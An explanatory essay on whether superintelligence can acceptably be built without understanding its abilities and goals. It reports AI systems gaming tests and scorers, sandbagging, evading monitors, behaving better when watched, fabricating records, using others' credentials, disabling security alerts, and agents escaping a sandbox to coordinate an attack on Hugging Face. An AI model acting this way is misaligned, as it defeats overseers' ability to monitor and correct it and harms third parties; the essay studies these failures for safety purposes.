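# Can It Be Acceptable to Build Superintelligence Without Understanding Its Abilities and Goals?

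## What is being proposed, and what would be unknown?

Superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans at almost all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built one. The idea goes back at least to the 1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote of an "ultraintelligent machine" that would surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, imagine cheap machines that could replace almost all human labour, including scientific research, and that might quickly design better versions of themselves, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Forecasts of when such systems will arrive vary widely. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a range of one to ten years, while the computer scientist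 Melanie Mitchell thinks that present systems are nowhere near the general capabilities of humans.

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or humanity intend. A "goal" here is any outcome the system's actions reliably work towards, whether or not the system has an inner desire for it. Developers and humanity may intend different things. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that states will sponsor the most powerful systems and want them to serve national interests, so a system could closely match its makers' wishes and still be bad for everyone else.

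An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. In the second case, people could survive, and perhaps live comfortably, but have no further say in what happens to them. An existential catastrophe differs from other disasters because it is permanent, so nobody could apply its lessons afterwards. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, a 2025 survey of opinion, describes a school of thought which holds that if people switched on a superintelligence before solving alignment, they could never regain control of it or change its goals.

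### The case for going ahead

Dean Ball, who leads strategic futures work at the AI developer OpenAI, wrote in September 2026 that experts have reached, or will soon reach, the point where they cannot robustly guarantee that the most advanced systems will not do dangerous and unpredictable things. Exame's *'É hora de encerrar a corrida da IA', diz executivo da OpenAI* (2026) quotes him as saying that it is hard, almost by definition, to predict what something smarter than you will do. Ball concluded that racing towards such systems would be madness. Others accept much the same premise but conclude that developers should proceed.

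The case for building superintelligence begins with the size of the benefits. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that a superintelligence could speed up medicine enough to cure most of what kills them, including ageing. It could also advise on globally important decisions and help counter new bioweapons. Because holding back is therefore dangerous too, he compares the choice to risky surgery for a fatal illness.

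Before a superintelligence exists, safety researchers can study weaker precursors and develop theory, but they do not know what its final design will be. Once it exists, they can test it in confinement and perhaps use its abilities to speed up their work. Bostrom expects rapid safety progress in the first weeks or months, then slower gains. If he is right, researchers can gain much of the understanding that critics demand in advance only by building the system.

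The last argument for going ahead is historical. In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen observes that when printing and fossil fuels were new, nobody had much idea what would follow, and that the world is better for having gone ahead. He adds that the calm of recent decades is ending anyway, so staying put is not an option. On this view, waiting for full understanding would mean waiting forever, and people would go on dying in the meantime.

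This is a serious argument, and its best-known defender, Bostrom, is careful about its scope. The critic Haggstrom notes in *full speed ahead* that Bostrom has neither withdrawn his earlier warnings about extinction nor joined those who would welcome AI as humanity's successor. Bostrom's model counts only the interests of people alive today, and according to a note that accompanies an online copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a verdict on the best timing, all things considered, would need other factors too. The heads of the leading companies do not now defend building superintelligence regardless of speed, either. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, grants in Hindustan Times' *AI 'doomsday' debate* that not building would deprive humanity of the benefits, but calls building too fast "reckless".

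The phrase "full understanding" is the weak point, because hardly any engineering decision rests on it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) ask for understanding sufficient for the decision at hand. The decision-maker should be able to explain their understanding of three things, and revise it when challenged: the system in its setting, the argument that it is safe, and the decision itself, including why they framed it as they did. They may use simplified models that are true enough for the purpose. As uncertainty grows, the evidence may shift from direct measurement of a system to theoretical argument about systems of its kind. The decision-maker must also write down what they do not understand and whether it matters. Barrett and colleagues have tried the method on only two scenarios, and have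 not yet checked whether their proposed tests measure what a decision-maker understands. Still, their standard is harder to dismiss as a demand to wait forever, and it makes the answer depend on which decision is being made.

### Training, deployment and latitude

"Building superintelligence" covers at least three decisions. A developer must decide whether to train the system, whether to deploy it (first among its own staff and then among the public), and how much latitude to give it. Latitude is the freedom to act without prior approval, and it depends on the system's tools, its resources, and how far people can stop or correct it.

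The arguments for going ahead do not support all of these equally. Bostrom's point about knowledge supports training, because researchers could learn from a confined system. If anything, it is also a reason to keep the system confined until they have learnt what they can. Bostrom accepts this, and finds that for many settings of his model the best course is to reach the capability quickly and then pause before full deployment.

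The benefits are a much stronger reason to deploy a system than to give it wide latitude. A system could propose a drug while people still ran the trials, or advise a government that remained free to ignore it. The main gain from wide latitude is speed. Ball describes a company whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts and allocate the capital, and whose human managers only slow it down. Competition then gives the owners a strong motive to give up control, and if every firm does the same, people lose their primacy in the economy. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, a lecture in which he spoke for himself and not for the company, Ball says that many in the industry quietly assume some outcome like this. He rejects it, as does Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer at Meta, who in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* opposes any "handover" of society to AI.

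Keeping a system's latitude narrow is admittedly harder than it sounds. If nobody can follow the reasoning behind its proposals, approval becomes a formality, and a system meant only to advise is in effect making the decisions.

Companies have gradually come to treat development and deployment separately. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) required safeguards before deployment for systems with "High" capability, but required them during development as well only for "Critical" systems, which could open up new routes to severe harm. In September 2026, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that frameworks of this generation had concentrated on finished models. According to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, OpenAI now also writes a safety case before training runs that it expects to raise a model's abilities substantially. A safety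 case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

A company can decide against deploying a model without deciding against further training. OpenAI trained GPT-6.1 Astra and then chose not to release it. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi quotes the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who gave two reasons. The model was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it would push ahead on a task without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools even where that might be unsafe. OpenAI still hoped to continue training from the same base model.

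Danger can arise before the last of these three stages. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. The AI agents found a flaw in an internal service, reached the open internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find material that would raise their scores. OpenAI had not released the agents to the public, but their tools already gave them some latitude. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) now says that the company should train its most advanced models without live internet access. Whoever approves a training run therefore also decides how much the system can reach during that run.

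### Unknown abilities and unknown goals

The makers of a superintelligence might not know what it can do or what goals it would pursue. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) divides the risks in a similar way. The control problem is whether people could contain or switch off a system more capable than they are, and the alignment problem is whether its goals would stay consistent with human values.

Ignorance of both a system's abilities and its goals is more dangerous than ignorance of either alone. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path from a superintelligent system to human extinction that requires the system to be both misaligned and competent. The system need not intend harm, as long as it can make and carry out plans that end in disaster. Because this path requires both conditions, knowing about a system's abilities can partly make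 up for not knowing its goals, and vice versa.

| | Goals known to be good | Goals unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities known to be narrow | Both limits hold. Ordinary accidents and human misuse remain. | The system might aim at anything, but its abilities cap the damage. A chess program with strange goals can still only play chess. |
| Abilities unknown | The system might be able to do almost anything, but it would not set out to do harm. Mistakes, and a gradual loss of human control, remain possible. | Neither limit holds. Nobody can say what the system would attempt, or what would stop it. |

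The table shows extreme cases, and real systems fall somewhere between them. But a superintelligence cannot be in the top row, because it has broad abilities by definition. Its makers might not know exactly what it could do, but they would know that it could do many things. Any case for building it would therefore have to rest on its goals or on some substitute for narrowness.

Restricting the system's latitude is the obvious substitute. A very able system can do less without tools or a network connection. But the people who design the barrier must know roughly what it has to withstand, and in the bottom row that knowledge is missing. OpenAI similarly concluded from the Hugging Face break-in that sandboxing alone should not be trusted to contain highly capable models.

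Good goals are also a weaker limit than the table suggests. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports the view of Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. By the definition above, a permanent loss of control would be an existential catastrophe even if the system had good goals. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) quotes the two men as writing that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its own future. They want common limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, which amounts to a proposal to stay out of the bottom row for as long as people cannot monitor the systems in it.

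### Kinds of uncertainty

A person who rolls a fair die does not know the result but does know the odds. With long records, we can also know the odds that a common machine part will fail. An estimated probability is less certain because it is based on partial evidence, a model or expert judgement. Two careful people may give different estimates, but each can say what would change theirs. Under deep uncertainty, no one can defend a single probability for the outcomes that matter.

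There are no past superintelligences from which to calculate the odds of disaster, and people dispute whether those odds can be estimated at all. Someone can also give a number without having estimated them. Garton Ash (2026), in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of modern AI research, puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 50% because he has no idea how to work out the true figure. Since that number reflects ignorance, it should not carry the same weight in an argument as a 50% derived from evidence.

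Cowen takes deep uncertainty as a reason to stop arguing about disaster scenarios and go ahead. Scott Alexander's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, objects that being unable to predict the outcome is no evidence that it will be fine. This objection defeats any argument that disaster is unlikely because the outcome is unpredictable. It does not answer Cowen's separate claim that the old stability is ending whatever people choose, but that claim alone does not show that building a superintelligence nobody understands is the best choice.

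### What "acceptable" can mean

People who call a risk acceptable often mean that the expected gains from taking it exceed the expected losses. Bostrom uses the word this way in his tables of "acceptable" AI risk, which give the highest chance of everyone dying at which an immediate launch would still raise the quality-adjusted life expectancy of people now alive.

Others mean that the people exposed to the risk have permitted it. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he accused his former employers of "gambling with our lives", a complaint as much about whose lives were at risk as about the gamble itself. OpenAI itself says that whether to proceed with fully autonomous self-improvement must depend partly on "informed democratic choices", in a post quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

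In safety engineering, "acceptable" usually means that the probability and severity of harm stay below a recognised limit, however useful the activity is. Superintelligence has no agreed numerical limit of this kind. The nearest thing is a public statement from late 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people and cited in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The signatories call for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, together with "strong public buy-in". These conditions cover safety and public consent, but do not mention whether the benefits must outweigh the harms.

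The answers can easily differ. Suppose a developer could somehow show that its system carried a 5% chance of killing everyone and a 95% chance of curing nearly every disease. The gamble might well be worth it on balance for people alive today, but a safety limit of a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would rule it out. Whether people gave permission would depend on who was asked, since someone with a terminal illness has more to gain and less to lose than a healthy twenty-year-old. A project with negligible risk and no benefit would meet the safety limit but not be worthwhile on balance, and a misinformed public might vote for a project that failed both tests.

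Not knowing a system's abilities and goals also causes a different problem for each meaning of "acceptable". Striking a balance requires at least a rough probability. Applying a limit requires either a probability or a measurable substitute, such as a capability threshold, which is a level of ability that triggers extra safeguards. Permission requires people to know what they are agreeing to, and a developer who cannot say what its system will do or aim at can tell them little.

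## What do developers know about the abilities and goals of their systems?

Developers do not program a large AI model's abilities directly, but use a training process that adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model's outputs score well. They then have to find out what abilities and goals the model has. They can test it, watch it in use, read the reasoning it writes down, or try to interpret the internal numbers. Developers can learn a good deal from these methods about what current systems can do, but rather less about their goals.

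### Abilities

An evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or how it tends to behave, usually run before release. To test an ability, researchers collect tasks, give the model instructions, tools and a computing budget, and score the results. A model that solves a task without cheating has the ability, but researchers learn less from a failure, because the model might have succeeded with a better prompt, another tool or a larger budget. It might also have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

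A model's ability at a task is the best result anyone could get from it with any method. Testers try only some methods, so their best result is a lower bound on its ability. Safety decisions usually need an upper bound. For example, a regulator wants to know that a model cannot break into a power grid. Failed attempts cannot prove this, although failure after a long and skilful effort is decent evidence.

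Even the lower bound holds only if the successes are genuine. METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that tests AI models, ran into this problem in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR usually measures a model's 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains this as the time people would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It does not measure how long the model itself can run. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same software set-up. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon therefore depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating.

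| How METR scored cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR had said in May 2026 that its tasks could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts the highest estimate at nearly seven working weeks, far above that limit, and even the interval around the lowest estimate extends past 16 hours. METR considered none of the three estimates robust.

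It still had to judge whether the model could fully automate AI research, and it concluded that the model could not. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The judgement was reasonable and may well have been right, but it depended on the assumption that the new model was roughly as capable as its predecessors would suggest. This kind of reasoning would not detect a model that had jumped well ahead of the trend, which is what a developer of superintelligence would most need to detect.

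On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" that its next large model, Astra, had reached the Critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of striking test results. By 1 September it had run more tests, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that the model did meet the threshold, meaning that with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

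Defenders of evaluation can fairly count this as a success, since OpenAI found the ability before release and strengthened its safeguards. But the company found it after it had built the model. A careful developer can also say little more than "cannot rule out" when its tests establish only a lower bound on a model's abilities and that bound keeps rising. The developer must then either act as if the model has the ability or accept that it might.

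### Why good behaviour leaves the goal open

Developers cannot look up a system's goal. They infer it from behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour for a long time.

Suppose a developer trains a bookkeeping system on 1,000 sets of accounts. An automatic checker gives full marks whenever the books balance. In every training case the receipts are complete, so honest entries always balance. The system's perfect record would fit either the goal of keeping honest accounts or the goal of making the books balance.

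| | Goal: record every payment truthfully | Goal: get full marks from the checker |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 training cases, all receipts present | Enters the receipts, and the books balance | Enters the receipts, and the books balance |
| New case, one receipt missing | Leaves a gap and reports it | Invents an entry so that the books balance |

Bayes' rule makes the difficulty exact. Write T for the truthful goal, M for the goal of getting marks, and R for the training record. Then

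P(T | R) / P(M | R) = [P(T) / P(M)] × [P(R | T) / P(R | M)].

Either goal would produce exactly this record, so the last ratio is 1 and the odds are the same after training as before. Adding more cases of the same kind, however many, would not change them.

The developer can add cases with missing receipts and reward the system for reporting the gap honestly. That rules out the goal of just making the books balance, but not the goal of reporting gaps honestly only when somebody might check. Somebody always checks during training, so a system with this second goal behaves differently from a truthful one only when it concludes that nobody is checking.

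None of this is evidence that a system has a bad goal. Before training, a truthful goal may already have been much more likely, perhaps because the model had learnt from a great deal of human writing in which bookkeepers record what happened. Models also often carry good behaviour over to new situations. But the developer's confidence then depends partly on a belief about how training generalises, which the record of good behaviour cannot justify by itself. This belief matters more as a system becomes more capable, because a very capable system has options that no training case offered.

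Bad behaviour can be hard to interpret too. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that a user told one of OpenAI's agents not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent apparently took the order to cover monitoring notifications and switched off security alerts. An observer who saw only the missing alerts might have suspected the agent of trying to escape oversight.

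### Evaluation awareness

The natural way to tell the truthful bookkeeper from the one that is honest only under inspection is to watch the system when it does not expect inspection. Evaluation awareness, a system's recognition that it is being tested, makes this harder and makes test behaviour weaker evidence of behaviour in use.

A cue about oversight can substantially change the choices of some models. *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, by Fadelli, describes an experiment by Ray, Srivastava and colleagues on ten models, most of them well behind the present frontier. The researchers gave each model everyday dilemmas with two options. One option followed a rule but set aside some value, such as sympathy, and the other expressed the value. The models chose with no rule, with the rule and a cue that nobody would monitor the answer, and with the rule and a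 cue that somebody might. Averaged over 32 values, the models followed the rule more often when they might be monitored, by about 5 to 50 percentage points depending on the model. The researchers worded the rule differently for each value, so they could not fully separate the effect of the value from the effect of the wording. Breaking a rule out of sympathy is also not always bad behaviour.

A newer model reacted to a much smaller cue. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a honeypot, a task with a deliberately tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt opened with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, from 57% to 53%.

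Fable 5.2 also had a cheating rate near zero on most of the other honeypots in the author's benchmark, and the author at first thought Anthropic might have solved the cheating problem. But the model cheated when the author gave it an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws. When the author looked more closely at the honeypots, some of the model's solutions also did not match its descriptions of them. The author did the work in a couple of days, chose the most telling prompt change from earlier experiments, and calls the findings tentative. If they hold up, a developer who relied only on the honeypots would have thought the model far more honest than it was.

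Developers cannot correct test results simply by assuming that models behave somewhat worse in use. Infobae reports that in November 2026 Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published a study that tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with the models' behaviour in similar cases from OpenAI's anonymised records of Codex, its coding tool. All six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

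The models' written reasoning suggests why. It mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, against 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to have mattered more. Attempts succeeded 61.3% of the time when the model guessed correctly, but only 22.8% of the time when it guessed that the test measured resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants malicious instructions in material that a model reads. A model that suspects a planted instruction has a reason to ignore the warning. The researchers matched test cases to real ones only approximately, and six models are a small sample.

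Evaluation awareness can make a model look better or worse than it is, depending on what it thinks the examiner wants, so developers cannot correct for this by lowering every score by a fixed amount. OpenAI also finds that each generation of models detects tests more readily than the last, so an environment that seemed realistic to one model may seem artificial to its successor. Models can detect even simulations built from real conversations if the simulated tools return inconsistent answers.

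OpenAI supplements fixed tests by observing models during training and use, and by giving auditing agents a great deal of computing power to search for failures. These audits have found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that were holding them up, and fabricated records without telling the user. Audits are good at proving that a failure exists, but as with ability tests, finding nothing may only mean that the auditors searched in the wrong places.

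### Reading the reasoning and the internals

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they act, which researchers call a chain of thought. This text has been developers' most useful source for learning why a model did something, but it is becoming less useful. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and better able to control what it writes there. Forkast reports scores for that control of 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for Astra.

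*Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's system card for the model, the document in which a developer reports its tests. OpenAI tested Astra under ordinary conditions, in which testers left the model's signals alone, and under adversarial conditions, in which they pushed it to evade its monitors. Under adversarial conditions, according to OpenAI, Astra could underperform on evaluations without detection and could sometimes get past the monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. The company found no sign that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking text. It also stresses that the model mostly showed these skills when instructed to, and that it crosses safety and security limits less often than its predecessor.

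Future models may be designed in ways that make their reasoning harder to read. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information repeatedly through the same part of the network, so the model can do more of its reasoning before it writes anything. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent it sets. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project warned that others might go further in this direction even if OpenAI did not, and he urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

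If the text a model writes becomes uninformative, developers will need interpretability, which means working out what a model is doing from its internal numbers. They can already use it to detect some things that a model does not write down. cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic used interpretability in auditing Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readings linked the model's recognition that it was being tested to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

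That improves on counting how often a model mentions a test. But cheema points out that the system card gives almost no estimate of how much, or even in which direction, the recognition changed the model's behaviour. Readers learn that test awareness shaped a choice in a large share of the audits, but they can't tell whether to trust the model more or less because of it. Researchers could in principle find out by suppressing the internal signal, running the same task again and comparing the results.

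Finding one state is also much easier than identifying a model's goal. The investigators had a definition of the state they were looking for, but researchers can't define a goal that nobody has thought of. A model also may not have a single goal stored in one place.

Anthropic asks its models to behave the same way whether or not they think they are being tested, a property cheema calls evaluation invariance. If a model had this property, its ability to recognize tests would be harmless. But to confirm that it does, a developer must compare how the model behaves in tests with how it behaves in situations it believes are real. For a very capable system, observations of the second kind may come too late to be useful.

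### What the Hugging Face incident revealed

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case so far of a developer misjudging what its systems could and would do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company meant the agents taking ExploitGym, a hacking test, to work separately and without internet access. It had tested the sandbox. It monitored the chain of thought in many of its training runs, but not in this evaluation.

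Staff from METR and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices reconstructing what the agents did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found one another and set up a shared message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Together they did things that METR thinks even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have done alone. This is another reason to treat test results as lower bounds, since a test of one agent does not measure what hundreds can do together.

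A team at the company noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who led the response to a security problem in early July did not know how significant the agents' communication was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. A developer's knowledge therefore depends partly on whether information reaches the people making decisions. Barrett and colleagues' standard, which requires decision-makers to be able to explain their own understanding, is aimed at this kind of failure.

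The agents' motive was narrow for an attack of this scale. Many had been given tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, and they tried to get a pass by other means. METR had AI agents classify the written reasoning of 100 participants that joined during the peak hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer (the program that would mark their work), 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping their peers. An agent could have several motives, but when the classifier had to name a main one, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. METR had no time to check these labels in detail.

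OpenAI instead calls the search for solutions a primary driver. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because most agents expressed both interests and OpenAI also describes how often the agents reasoned about the scorer. In both accounts, the agents wanted to pass the test, and neither describes a plan to harm Hugging Face or to gain power for its own sake. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of the joint inquiry, adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Their extensive efforts to falsify records were aimed at the automatic scorer.

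Like the missing receipt in the bookkeeping example, an impossible task separates the goal of solving the problem from the goal of getting the mark. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training had then reinforced it, which may have made the model more likely to cheat later. The agents expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for days after most of them had an answer that would have passed. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, and the whole effort gained them nothing.

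The agents' readiness to help one another was more surprising. Some gave up their own chance of success to gather information for the group, which their instructions had not asked them to do. OpenAI believes that the habit of unauthorised communication grew out of training in which agents legitimately worked together. If so, a useful behaviour that the company had taught carried over into a setting where nobody wanted it. OpenAI quotes some agents that judged the activity unethical and left. But METR found that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task and very rarely held back as a result.

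The investigators say there was much they could not establish. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. Sol made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They had no access to the main model. The scope agreed with OpenAI did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity, calls the incident a major warning shot, and possibly the last.

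### From present systems to far more capable ones

There is a good case that developers understand present systems well enough to manage them. In an Anthropic study of August 2026, AI systems carrying out alignment research mitigated all ten of the alignment failures they targeted. This is the most direct support yet for Bostrom's hope that capable systems will help make such systems safe sooner. In their system cards, developers rate the present risk from misalignment as low. When OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, it recorded about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour with Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol.

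The Hugging Face incident supports this view in part. The agents wrote down their intentions plainly. OpenAI concluded that its current monitors, had they been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. However, it had refined the monitors used in its review with the incident in mind, so the result may overstate how well they work. The company also found that the instructions and software around its public products could reduce the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. On this reading, OpenAI made a correctable mistake by failing to use the means it had to see the problem.

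The argument is strong for systems that misbehave openly. METR made the same point in its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol. It found the model's visible cheating and concealment somewhat reassuring because, if OpenAI could catch these, it would probably also catch more dangerous tendencies. But METR cautioned that if future models appear to misbehave much less, training could have either improved their goals or taught them to avoid detection, and both would produce the same clean record.

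The fall in Astra's flags could mean that it misbehaves less, that monitors miss more of its misbehaviour, or both. Astra behaves better in OpenAI's alignment tests, but it is also harder to monitor. The most likely explanation is that much of the improvement is real, since OpenAI saw Astra evade monitors mainly when testers pushed it to. But this evidence will get weaker if models keep getting better at recognising tests and controlling what they write.

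The ten mitigated failures were targets that somebody had already identified, so progress on them is little evidence of how many failures remain unknown. Automated researchers also need supervision, and METR's trouble with its own analysis agents suggests how hard that becomes when the AI produces more work than people can check. A more capable assistant would make fewer mistakes, but it would also be harder to catch if it were misleading its supervisors.

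METR adds that it worries less about the goals of current models because their limited abilities do more to prevent a catastrophic loss of control. It expects alignment to matter more as abilities grow. A low risk rating for a system today can therefore be accurate but provide little evidence about its goals, because the rating partly reflects what the system cannot yet do. A superintelligence would, by definition, lack that protection.

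Tests that don't depend on the system's good faith would provide the evidence that carries over best to superintelligence. OpenAI's adversarial tests of Astra are a step towards this, because they check whether the monitors would work against a model that was trying to evade them. But to run such a test on a superintelligence, developers would need an equally capable opponent. The only candidate might be the superintelligence itself, instructed to evade the monitors as well as it can, and if it had something to hide, it would have good reason to do badly on purpose.

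## How likely is catastrophe, and can anyone know?

A developer who doesn't know what a superintelligence would do or aim at may still have an opinion on how likely it is to cause a disaster. Researchers have published many such opinions as percentages, from well under 1% to near certainty. The figures differ partly because researchers disagree and partly because they are answering different questions.

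When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, the company's head of alignment, Evan Hubinger, publicly agreed with him. Nautilus' *AI Engineers Are Having Their Oppenheimer “Destroyer of Worlds” Moment* quotes Hubinger putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, gives about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), and expects people's actions over the next two to ten years to decide the matter. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave a figure of 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown (*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, 2026).

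In a 2023 interview, Dario Amodei gave his much-quoted range of 10 to 25% for the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation, which need not kill everyone. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC in December 2024 that he saw a 10 to 20% chance of human extinction within thirty years. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he said in September 2026 that 10% within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, and also that "Nobody knows how to estimate it".

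Other figures come from groups. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest survey, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives that survey's figures for catastrophe. Mandel's *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception* (2023) reports the results of a forecasting tournament that compared 32 AI experts with 89 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of forecasting on short-range questions.

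| Who | Date | Event | Time span | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Human extinction from AI | By 2100 | None | Median 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 2022 | Human extinction from AI | By 2100 | None | Median 3% |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | December 2024, published September 2026 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | None | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
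| Amodei | 2023 | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation | None | None | 10 to 25% |
| Hinton | December 2024 | Human extinction | 30 years | None | 10 to 20% |
| Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | None | Above 10% |
| Irving | October 2026 | Everyone dies | Decided in 2 to 10 years | None | About 50% |
| Max Tegmark, MIT | September 2026 | People lose control of AI | "Next few decades" | A completely unfettered race | "Way above 50%" |
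| Williams | September 2026 | Human extinction | 3 years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | 70% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares | 2025 | Everyone dies | None | Somebody builds superhuman AI with present methods | Near certainty |

### What each number measures

The estimates cover different periods, so they cannot be ranked by the last column alone. Hubinger's 10% covers ten years, while Hinton's 10 to 20% covered thirty. If the danger were the same every year, Hubinger's figure would mean at least 1% a year, and Hinton's between about 0.35% and 0.75%. Hubinger's estimate is therefore more alarming, although it looks lower.

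The conditions attached to an estimate can matter even more. Someone might agree with Yudkowsky and Soares that superhuman AI built with present methods would be catastrophic, but think there is only a one-in-five chance that anybody will build it. That person would put the overall risk from this source at about 20%. The estimates from Williams and from Tegmark, whom CBS News interviewed, are also conditional. They forecast what will happen if nobody intervenes, so they could be correct even if governments step in and nothing terrible follows.

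The tournament question covered only extinction, while the survey question also counted severe and permanent disempowerment, so a researcher could answer 3% to the first and 10% to the second without contradiction. People often overlook this difference when they repeat the numbers. In an interview with TVW, a broadcaster in Washington State, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) described the survey's median as roughly a 10% chance that the technology kills everyone if people keep building it. The survey question was not limited to extinction and did not include the condition that people keep building the technology.

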